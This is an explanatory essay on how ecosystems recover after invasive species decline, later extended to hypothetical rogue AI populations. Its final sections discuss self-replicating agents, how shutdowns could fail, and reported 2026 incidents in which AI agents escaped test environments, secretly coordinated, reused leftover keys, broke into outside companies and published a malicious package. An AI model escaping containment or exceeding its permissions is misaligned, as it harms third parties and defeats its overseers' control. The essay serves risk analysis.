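One of the longest records of a natural decline comes from Vilas County in northern Wisconsin, where people introduced the rusty crayfish in the 1960s. *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines* (Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues, 2023) compares ten lakes there using surveys from 1987, 2002, 2011 and 2020. Divers recorded water plants along 25-metre lines, and the teams collected snails from mud, plants and stones. Crayfish do little harm to plants or snails at catches below about five males per trap, so the researchers used that threshold to sort the lakes.

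| Lakes | Crayfish, 1987–2020 | Water plants in 2020 | Snails in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 "high" lakes | above the threshold in most surveys | scarce | scarce |
| 3 "low" lakes | below the threshold in most surveys | abundant | most abundant |
| 2 "bust" lakes | highest in 1987, then falling | between high and low lakes | between high and low lakes |
| 2 "boom-bust" lakes | low in 1987, high in 2002 and 2011, low in 2020 | similar to low lakes | between high and low lakes |

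Crayfish were still abundant in the boom-bust lakes in 2011, so the plants there took at most nine years to match the low lakes in abundance and number of species. Much of the old mix of species returned too. In one of these lakes, the two most common plants in 1987 were also the two most common in 2020. In the other, a water milfoil that had been the fourth most common plant in 1987 was still missing in 2020.

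Plants recovered less in the bust lakes, although crayfish had been declining there for up to 33 years. The full recovery that Flood and colleagues cite therefore occurred in the lakes with the shorter decline. As late as 2011, plants were no more abundant in the bust lakes than in the high lakes, so a study that ended that year would have found no recovery after 24 years. Szydlowski and colleagues suggest that the bust lakes lagged because crayfish numbers had been high there for longer. Each group had only two lakes, so some other difference between the groups could also be responsible.

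The plants did better than an earlier study had predicted. That study found fewer seeds in mud from invaded lakes than in mud from uninvaded ones, and concluded that the plants might need replanting. But many of these species spread from existing plants, so a few survivors may have been enough. In the Scottish oak woods, by contrast, a lack of seed held back recovery.

Snails recovered after the plants, even though they can move around a lake faster than most of these plants can spread. Szydlowski and colleagues think the snails lagged because they depend on the plants, which shelter them from fish and carry the film of algae they eat. The order of recovery fits this explanation, but the study did not test it. Fish may also have held the snails back. When researchers trapped most of the crayfish in Sparkling Lake, plants recovered but bottom-living invertebrates did not, perhaps because fish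 had also increased.

The snail counts are also hard to compare between years. Snails declined over the years even in the low lakes, where crayfish had never been common. The 2011 and 2020 surveys took place two to three weeks later in the summer than the earlier ones, so many snails may already have bred and died. The analysis counted only live snails, and about 75% of those collected in 1987 were alive, compared with 43% in 2020. A late survey should lower the count in every lake, so comparing lakes within one year is safer than comparing one year with another. Compared that way, the snails had clearly recovered only partly.

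The recovery may not last, since the returning plants could shelter young crayfish from fish and allow another boom. It also does not make up for past losses, which by one estimate included $1.5 million a year in lost fishing opportunities in Vilas County for the first 30 years of the invasion.

### Cane toads in Australia

*Using a natural population collapse of an invasive species* (Brown and Shine, 2019) reports that cane toad numbers at a study site in tropical Australia fell by 98% in 27 months. None of the 19 native species monitored over that period increased.

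The proposed explanation is that the toads had already done most of their harm by wiping out local populations of large predators soon after arriving, so few predators were left to benefit when toad numbers later fell. The remaining toads also still endanger any predator that returns, because eating just one can be fatal.

Two years is a short time for large predators to recover. If a population fell to 5% of its old size and then grew by 20% a year, it would reach only about 7.5% after 27 months. It would need more than 16 years to recover fully, and a survey could easily miss the early growth. Toads may never have harmed other species on the list, in which case those species had nothing to recover from. The study is therefore good evidence against a quick recovery but provides little evidence about the next 20 years.

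Brown and Shine conclude that culling toads in places they have already colonized is likely to help native species less than keeping toads out of new areas. They also suggest training vulnerable predators to avoid toads before the toads arrive.

### Argentine ants in New Zealand

The aggressive Argentine ant can form dense networks of cooperating nests and displace other ants. Observers first found it in New Zealand in Auckland in 1990. According to *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, Cooling and colleagues later studied 150 sites with records of the ant and found that 40% of the populations had disappeared. Many others had shrunk from numerous nests across several hectares to one or two nests.

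*Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, a thesis on the same invasion, reports that the populations survived an average of 14.1 years. Ant communities at formerly invaded sites in Auckland were indistinguishable from those at sites the ant had never invaded. The researchers reported the collapse in 2011, so if a population arrived in 1990 and lasted 14 years, the resident ants had about seven years to recover.

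Some scientists doubted that the ants had gone. Darren Ward, a researcher at New Zealand's Landcare Research, argued in the institute's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011) that most of the missing nests had probably just moved. He added that pest controllers or householders had killed some of the ants, and that surveyors using the methods of the time had only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants where they were present.

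If all 150 populations were still alive and surveyors had a 50–60% chance of finding each one, they would miss 60 to 75 of them. The reported 40% loss is 60 populations, so missed ant populations could in principle account for all of it.

The recovery of other ant species is evidence against this explanation, at least in Auckland. The thesis found fewer ants of other species foraging above ground where Argentine ants were more abundant. If large numbers of Argentine ants had escaped notice at the formerly invaded sites, the resident ants there should still have been suppressed. Their recovery suggests that the invader had become scarce, but it cannot show whether the decline was natural or due to poison. The researchers wrote cautiously of an "apparent recovery" in a passage quoted in Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand*.

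The ants had also done relatively little damage. The thesis found no discernible effect on ants that forage underground, and most other groups of insects and similar animals were unaffected. Native colonies probably survived close by and could move back in.

### Other natural declines

Szydlowski and colleagues cite two more recoveries after natural declines. In a California stream, native grazing invertebrates regained their abundance during a ten-year study of the New Zealand mudsnail's decline. Native plants recovered more slowly from giant hogweed, a tall herb that shades out its neighbours. Their number and productivity recovered about three decades after the hogweed began to decline, according to a survey of sites invaded between 11 and 48 years earlier. That estimate comes from comparing sites invaded at different times, which may also have differed in other ways.

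Four of these five natural declines were followed by signs of recovery. The exception was the toads' decline, which was also by far the shortest study. These results can't be used to estimate what share of ecosystems recover, because researchers did not choose the five cases at random and several of the studies measured only one or two groups of native species. None of the studies tested recovery after a native species had become extinct everywhere.

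### What happens after removal

Far more studies cover removals. A 2018 review gathered 151 studies that assessed recovery over time after an invader was removed. In 31% of cases, the ecosystem did not recover or its condition worsened, for example because other invasive species increased. The other 69% combines positive results with mixed ones, in which some things improved and others did not, so it is not a recovery rate.

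Recovery was more likely in places with little human disturbance and few other invaders. Animals recovered more often than plant communities or processes such as nutrient cycling. This fits Pearson and colleagues' finding that other non-native plants gained more than native ones after weed control.

The review also found that complete eradication was no more likely to bring recovery than suppression by at least 90%. That is encouraging for natural busts, which often leave a remnant population. Survivors can still do harm in some cases, however, since even a few cane toads can kill predators. The 151 studies also cover many kinds of ecosystem, so the average might not show an advantage that eradication has in some of them.

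The strongest results come from islands. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* counts more than 1,200 attempts to eradicate mammals such as rats and cats, with an average success rate of 85%, where success means the mammals were gone. The paper also reports clear evidence that native species recovered afterwards. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* reports benefits in habitats near the shore as well as on land.

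Some native species have returned to islands from which they had vanished. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites a meta-analysis by Jones and colleagues that documented 123 such recolonizations. The paper also describes how the endangered Aleutian Canada goose recovered after people removed foxes from Alaskan islands.

A count of returns, however, leaves out the species that could have returned but did not, so it cannot give a rate of return. Birds also reach islands more easily than land snails do. Most of the islands have been small, with 78% of successful rodent eradications on islands of less than 100 hectares. When a predator collapses across part of a continent, the nearest source of native colonists may be much farther away, and the predator may itself return from the surrounding land.

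Soils can recover too. *The Legacy of Plant Invasion* describes a study in Hawaii of *Morella faya*, an invasive nitrogen-fixing tree. Five to seven years after the tree was removed, the soil's capacity to turn ammonium into nitrate was statistically similar to that of uninvaded soil, and so were the microbes that carry out the first step. On one of the South African sites cleared of *Acacia saligna*, another nitrogen fixer, soil nitrate was still raised ten years after clearing. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the Hawaiian study measured how fast the soil could produce nitrate, while the South African study measured how much nitrate it contained.

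### Which parts of plant diversity return

A field experiment in China suggests that counting species can miss an early stage of recovery. For *How does plant diversity recover after invasive species removal?*, Li and Lv spent three years studying an abandoned subtropical field where Canadian goldenrod was the main invader. They left some plots alone, and from others they removed the goldenrod, the less common invaders or all the invaders. Each summer they recorded how much ground each species covered.

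They tracked three kinds of diversity:

- taxonomic diversity: how many species there are
- phylogenetic diversity: how distantly related the species are
- functional diversity: how much the species differ in traits such as height or leaf shape

Removing invaders increased diversity, partly because new species arrived and fewer disappeared. But the strongest changes came from species already present. Their shares of the ground became more equal, and the plants that gained most were distantly related and had different traits. *Multidimensional diversity recovery following invasive species removal* (2025) attributes the recovery of phylogenetic and functional diversity to these shifts in abundance.

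Plant diversity can rise without any new species. In a hypothetical plot, daisies cover 90% of the vegetated ground, grasses 5% and legumes 5%. The chance that two random points fall on different plant families is 1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 19%. If the shares change to 50%, 30% and 20% with the same species present, the chance rises to 62%.

Li and Lv propose using such shifts as an early sign of successful restoration, though they would suggest improvement without proving full recovery. If the calculation included the invaders, some of the gain in evenness may simply result from removing a dominant plant. Three years is too short to show whether the new balance lasts or whether absent natives eventually arrive.

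### The pooled evidence on legacies

The preprint *Leaving a trace* pools its 46 studies using the log response ratio, the natural logarithm of one group's mean divided by another's:

lnRR = ln(mean of group A / mean of group B)

The same partial recovery can give a positive or negative log ratio, depending on which groups the researchers compare. The meadow in the opening example had 20 native species before the invasion, 10 under the invader and 16 after the collapse. Comparing the recovering meadow with an uninvaded one gives ln(16/20), or −0.22. Comparing it with one that is still invaded gives ln(16/10), or +0.47.

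The supplement to *Leaving a trace* reports the following pooled results, converted here from log ratios to percentages. It does not define the two groups or separate native from non-native plants. "Not significant" means chance could explain the difference.

| Measure | Observations | Overall | Under 5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cover or biomass | 88 | −29% | −20% | −39% |
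| Plant performance | 400 | +4% | −1% (not significant) | +29% |
| Number of species | 45 | +1% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) |
| Soil nutrients | 82 | +3% (not significant) | −8% (not significant) | +41% |
| Soil pH | 33 | +4% | +2% (not significant) | +7% (not significant) |

The first row comes from a log ratio of −0.34 overall and −0.49 beyond five years. If the overall ratio compares formerly invaded ground with never-invaded ground, plant cover or biomass was about 29% lower on the formerly invaded ground (95% confidence interval 15% to 40%), which would be a substantial lasting effect. But if it compares formerly invaded ground with ground where the invader still grows, the lower total could simply reflect the invader's absence.

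The figures suggest that the effect can last more than five years, but the difference between the two periods is weak evidence that it grows. The confidence interval is 9–30% for legacies of less than five years and 10–58% for longer ones, so the first falls almost entirely within the second. The data for each period may also come from different sites, and researchers may be more likely to return after many years to the places that were worst affected.

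Plant communities may not have recovered, even though there was no significant effect on the number of species. A site that lost five native species and gained five weeds would still have the same number of species. The positive results for plant performance are also ambiguous, because some of the pooled experiments grew invasive plants as well as native ones in the altered soil. Better growth could mean that natives had recovered or that weeds were benefiting from extra nutrients.

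The individual results also disagree far more than chance would allow. Statisticians describe this disagreement with a measure called I²:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Q is a weighted total of the differences between individual results and their average, and k is the number of results. If results differed only because of random sampling error, Q would be about k − 1 and I² about zero. For plant performance, Q is about 4,114 and k is 400, so I² is about 90%. Most of the variation therefore reflects real differences between species, sites or methods. The supplement gives an I² of 89% for cover or biomass, but calculating I² from the Q listed beside it gives about 99%.

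The average effect of −29% is a poor prediction for any particular site, as a rough calculation shows. If the 88 results for cover or biomass were independent and counted about equally, the width of the confidence interval would imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 on the log scale. About 95% of true effects would then lie between an 86% reduction and a nearly fourfold increase, and about a third would be increases.

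Publication bias may also inflate the average effect, because researchers may leave weak or null results unpublished. Egger's test, which checks whether small, imprecise studies tend to report different effects from large ones, detected this pattern for plant performance and soil nutrients but not for cover or biomass. The pattern can be a sign of publication bias, but it can also arise for other reasons, for example if small pot experiments produce stronger effects than large field studies.

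According to an estimate in the supplement, it would take 1,452 unpublished results averaging zero to make the overall effect on plant performance non-significant. Fewer might be enough, because the 400 published observations come from only 19 publications, so many of them probably share the same soil, species and methods. The unpublished results might also point in the opposite direction instead of averaging zero.

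### Effects that change while the invader is present

Thakur and colleagues found that native plant losses deepen during an invasion while many soil effects weaken, but they measured time from the invader's arrival, not from its decline, so their results don't measure recovery. Soil effects might be weaker in older invasions because microbes have adjusted, because the invader has become less abundant, or because those invasions happen to be on more resistant soils. We can't infer from any of these explanations how the soil would change if the invader disappeared. In South Africa, for example, nitrate was even higher on ground cleared of *Acacia saligna* than under the living trees.

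The plant losses help predict recovery indirectly, since a long invasion leaves fewer natives to recolonize the ground. This may be one reason the Wisconsin lakes that had high crayfish numbers for longer recovered less, though the evidence from so few lakes is weak. *Global Invader Impact Network (GIIN)* describes a standard protocol for studying invasive plants, in which researchers remove the invader from some plots to measure more directly which effects persist.

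### Recovery times

The table groups the evidence by how long recovery took. The times are approximate because they depend on when researchers returned to the site.

| Time | What recovered or failed to recover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Water plants after a recent crayfish collapse | They matched low-crayfish lakes within nine years in two lakes (Szydlowski and colleagues). |
| Years | Ants that forage above ground | Formerly invaded communities in Auckland resembled uninvaded ones (*Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*). |
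| Years | Grazing invertebrates after a mudsnail decline | They regained their abundance during a ten-year study of one California stream. |
| Years | Nitrate production in soil | It returned to uninvaded levels 5–7 years after the removal of *Morella faya* (*The Legacy of Plant Invasion*). |
| Decades | Native plants after giant hogweed | Their number and productivity recovered after about 30 years. |
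| Decades, still incomplete | Snails in crayfish lakes | They had partly returned after up to 33 years of crayfish decline (Szydlowski and colleagues). |
| Decades, still incomplete | Seabird nutrients on New Zealand islands | Levels were still intermediate 7–32 years after mammal eradication. |
| Decades, still incomplete | Woodland grasses and herbs after rhododendron | They had barely recovered 30 years after clearing, probably for lack of seed. |
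| Unknown | Predators poisoned by cane toads | No monitored native species increased within 27 months of the start of the toads' decline (Brown and Shine). |
| Never | Species with no living members | The losses include the Guam flycatcher and at least 29 species of *Partula* snail. |

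## How far the comparison extends to rogue AI populations

Nobody has recorded a rogue AI population that boomed and then collapsed. The ecological evidence can suggest what might happen after such a collapse, but only if AI populations would grow and shrink roughly as living populations do.

### What a rogue AI population would need

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions, such as writing code or sending messages, and carries them out with software tools. A company that runs a million authorized agents has a large population but not a rogue one, because it can stop them. A rogue population would need four things:

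- copies of a model: either the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, or continued access to a model that someone else runs
- computing power: enough hardware to run every copy
- income: money or other resources to pay for the hardware
- replacement: the ability to start new copies at least as fast as people shut old ones down

The first requirement can be a weak point. Agents that reach their model through a company's online service stop working if the company closes the account, but a developer can't recall weights that someone else has copied.

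METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, described the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. In its scenario, model weights spread beyond the developer's control, and agents then earn money, obtain more computing power and become hard for the authorities to shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population, but that does not mean one is likely.

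By 2026 there was more evidence about copying. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These cases make the first requirement, copying, look easier to meet than it did in 2024. They provide much less evidence about income and replacement, which a population would need to last.

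### The case that AI could evolve

Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. In their reply, they defend a paper they published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In that paper, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Darwinian evolution requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others.

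In the paper's "breeder" scenario, people choose the criteria for success and control reproduction. This already happens. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes tools that improve prompts by repeated variation and selection, and a system called AutoML-Zero that rediscovered basic machine-learning ideas by evolving short programs. In the paper's "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, without anyone choosing the winners. One example is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, but the programs stayed inside a closed system.

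The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes why the researchers expect evolving AI to be hard to control. Any imperfect control favours the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers bred animals for traits that left them controllable, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken human control. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design. Since AI and people use some of the same resources, an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralized and complete.

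TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute those words to the researchers. In the institute's release, the researchers draw analogies with drug-resistant bacteria, pesticide-resistant pests, domestic animals and the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without intelligence. These analogies concern how a population escapes control, not what remains after it declines.

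The argument about imperfect control also depends on variation. If every copy is identical and runs in the same way, shutting down half of them leaves a population with the same traits as before. Selection can work only if the survivors differ from the copies that were shut down in some trait that new copies inherit.

### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 that AI is domesticated, not feral. He argues at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still decide which AI systems to copy, and that companies, regulators and customers mostly favour obedient and helpful ones.

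The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites coding agents, tests the new versions and builds on the successful ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry sees it as still a form of breeding, because people chose the coding tests.

Müller and colleagues also object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and that some users will select for engagement or for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and if a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's aims and not from blind evolution. That distinction helps explain where dangerous traits come from, but it matters less to people dealing with the resulting population.

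Boudry's other example is chess computers, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not automatically bring a drive for power. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes and runs code can cause trouble in far more ways.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong. Developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures during testing. They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, and that the possible harm is grave enough to justify regulation before the evidence is complete.

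Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genetics. He regards apparent deception in language models as imitation of human text, because no model's survival depends on whether the deception succeeds. He also warns that precaution can itself cause harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power.

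The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had already accepted that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry now thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and that it would then be very hard to eradicate. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how soon an AI might go feral and how bad that would be.

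Boudry expects an arms race between humans and rogue AIs without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey. But introduced predators are a major exception, as the losses of Guam's forest birds and the *Partula* tree snails showed. Boudry's rule fits species that have evolved together for a long time. A newly released AI population would more closely resemble an introduced species, although humans could learn to respond far faster than the snails could.

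A reader commenting on Boudry's first essay noted that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their domestic ancestors, so they remain much friendlier than wolves. A rogue AI population would likewise start from models that people had trained to be helpful. Those traits could persist for a while, but only if agents with them could still compete with agents without them.

### Evolution in a simulated market

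Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether unwanted traits can evolve without anyone asking for them. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In every round they answered the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

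Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a small chunk of text) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

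| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The fall to 10% is the important result, because nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less saved money, but they also skipped the working they needed to get the sums right. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

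The agents could not have planned this. They had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid the agents. The changes in the neutral condition were towards longer and more accurate answers, though they were not statistically significant. A bias in the rewriting therefore cannot explain the fall in accuracy, but it may explain part of the rise in the market with fines.

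The experiment supports Müller and colleagues' claim that selection under human rules can produce traits nobody wanted. It also shows that selection can work on heritable variation in just a paragraph of text, even when every agent uses the same model. But it does not show AI going feral, because the researchers wrote the market rules and did all the copying. It covers one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated.

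The population also could not collapse, because the researchers replaced every bankrupt agent at no cost to the others. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the last round was still losing 60 units a round, and only these replacements kept the population at 20. A rogue population would have to pay for its own replacements.

### Measuring growth and decline

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They want a reproducible way to tell when a deployed AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

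Ecology may provide some of the measures. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, *npj Complexity*, 2026) derives three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models. It presents them as illustrations of a method, not as a tested warning system. Such indicators also depend on the model used and on reliable counts, which people running or hunting rogue agents might not have or share. Past growth can mislead too, as it did with the African jewelfish, which stayed scarce for a long time before its population boomed.

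A separate, hypothetical example shows what would decide whether a rogue population grows. Suppose that agents spend all their profits on starting new copies:

dN/dt = [(y − c)/k − s] × N

- N is the number of running copies.
- y is the income of each copy per day.
- c is the daily cost of running it.
- k is the cost of starting a new copy.
- s is the fraction of copies that people shut down each day.

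The population grows only if each copy's daily profit, divided by the cost of starting a new copy, is greater than the fraction of copies that people shut down each day. If each copy earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run, and a new copy costs $40 to start, the population adds 5% a day. If people shut down 2% a day, it grows by 3% a day and doubles about every 23 days.

### What could make a population fade

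Four kinds of change could reverse that growth. The table changes one number at a time and separates what researchers have observed from what people have only argued.

| Cause | Change in the example | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shutdowns | People shut down 8% a day | Halves every 23 days | Argued |
| Lost access to models or computing power | Running a copy costs $11.50 | Halves every 92 days | Argued |
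| Patched systems | Income falls to $9 | No new copies, and the rest stop when their savings run out | Observed with computer viruses, according to Boudry; argued for AI |
| Competition from newer agents | Income falls to $10.40 | Halves every 69 days | Observed as replacement of lineages in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues; argued for rogue populations |

In the example, each copy makes so little profit that a modest loss of income or rise in costs turns growth into decline. A population with larger profits could withstand much more. If a company withdrew a model that all the agents relied on, the whole population could stop at once instead of halving every few months.

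Copies that share a model and software also share their weaknesses, so one security fix could affect them all. Selection may make a population more vulnerable to such a fix by reducing variety. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged per token, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

The aftermath would depend on the cause of the decline, as it does in ecology. If newer rogue agents outcompeted the old ones, the total number might not fall, as happened when quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels. Boudry proposes using well-behaved AI to hunt feral AI. This resembles biological control, and it would work only as long as people kept the hunting AI in check.

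### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison holds best for population growth. A few surviving agents could rebuild a population if conditions improved, and searchers would be most likely to miss them when they were rarest. The comparison also holds for incomplete control, which could leave a population that is harder to remove, provided that new copies inherit whatever helped the survivors. Like Guam's snakes, agents with many sources of income would not have to decline when they exhausted one of them.

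It breaks in at least five places:

| Feature | Invasive species | Rogue AI population | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying speed | Young must grow before they breed. | A new copy can start as soon as hardware is available. | Booms and rebounds could be much faster. |
| Human infrastructure | Most invaders find food and shelter for themselves. | Agents need power, hardware and networks that people maintain. | People can cut off supplies, though they may need the same supplies themselves. |
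| Deliberate planning | A snail cannot anticipate an eradication campaign. | An agent may be able to plan for one. | Behaviour before a bust may be a poor guide to behaviour after it. |
| Exact backups | Small remnants lose gene variants, and dormant seeds eventually die. | A stored copy stays identical for as long as the file is intact. | A count of zero running agents does not prove that the population has gone. |
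| Defenders who learn | Native species usually adapt over generations, if at all. | People can study an attack and share a fix. | The same population may do less harm the second time. |

Planning is the most disputed of these differences. *Instrumental succession* (2026) warns that people too readily assume advanced AI will behave like living things, whose goals evolution has shaped around reproduction. An agent can plan without any drive to survive. It might still seek more computing power because its task called for it or because a person told it to.

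An exact backup of a model resembles a seed that never ages, except that a person or another program has to start it. It would then run exactly as before, in a world that had changed. If people had patched the systems it used to exploit, or newer agents had taken its sources of income, it might be unable to pay for its own computing power.

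## What a faded rogue AI population could leave behind

As of November 2026, nobody has documented a self-sustaining rogue AI population. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

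The evidence about an aftermath is therefore partial. Most of it comes from incidents in which a company was running the agents and could stop them. It bears on five kinds of residue:

- harm that cannot be undone, such as deaths, destroyed records without backups, and disclosed secrets
- stolen credentials, hidden accounts and malicious software left in place
- machine-written or poisoned text that enters the training data of later models
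- leaked models, code and methods that other agents or criminals can reuse
- lasting changes in institutions, trust and dependence on AI

### Two incidents and their clean-up

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the nearest thing to a boom and bust so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, counts roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Message traffic peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders the next day. OpenAI supplied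 all the computing power, so the agents never had to support themselves.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | After a crash, OpenAI shuts down the software server that agents had taken over, revokes their credentials and brings a rebuilt server online. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and start a new message board. |
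| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | Agents in a separate test reuse keys left behind by the earlier activity. A monitoring tool raises an alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disables 311 storage areas used as message boards, and links its agents to the break-in. |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything running on the main model's family has stopped. |
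| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version of a model from that family. |

The attack had died down a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI's clean-up did not cause the decline. The earlier clean-up on 5 July did not last, partly because the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board around 26 May, eight weeks before responders disabled the boards.

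Anthropic's incidents involved far fewer agents but went unnoticed for longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, the company had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

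The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. In both companies' cases, repairs began within days once people knew what had happened, but finding out took much longer.

### Harm that cannot be undone

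A rogue AI population could do permanent harm in a short time. Agents that interfered with a hospital's equipment could kill patients, and agents that wiped an archive could destroy the only copy of a record. The population's later decline would not reverse these losses, just as the decline of an invasive species does not bring back a snail it drove extinct.

The accounts published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face describe disclosed secrets, but no deaths or destroyed archives. OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private data into public datasets. In the most serious Claude incident, the model extracted credentials from a company's systems and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

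How much of the damage from a leak can be repaired depends on what was leaked. A company can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't give a patient a new medical history. Deleting a public copy stops new readers but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI's agents used an account at another company to store stolen credentials and other files between 9 and 13 July, and OpenAI began removing the publicly accessible files around 20 July. Anyone who found those files before they were removed may still have them.

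Organizations usually restore destroyed or altered records from backups, but this works only if the backups predate the damage. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days. If an intruder starts altering its records and nobody notices for twelve weeks, as happened with Anthropic's earliest incidents, every backup the company still has was made after the alterations began. The company could restore an older copy kept offline, but it would lose everything entered since that copy was made.

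### Keys, accounts and software left in place

An intruder who has stolen a key or created a hidden account can return without breaking in again, and anyone else who finds the key can use it too. Leftover access is therefore more dangerous than its size suggests, because it can be used after the agents that obtained it are gone.

OpenAI found that agents running on a different internal model had come across a signing key and related code that the earlier activity had left in a readable part of the server. A signing key lets its holder issue passes that a system accepts as genuine. The agents used this one to regain administrator access on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. They benefited from conditions that other agents had created, much as a secondary invader benefits from soil changed by an earlier species.

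Some leftovers could have lasted much longer. On 9 July, agents obtained access passes that were valid for a year, though later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. Agents had also made a trusted name on the server deliver their own software. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had run it, but whoever next requested software under that name would have received the agents' version.

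In one of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model treated a public software registry as part of a simulation and published a malicious package there. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that automatically scans new packages. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package from the registry protected later users but did nothing about the stolen credentials.

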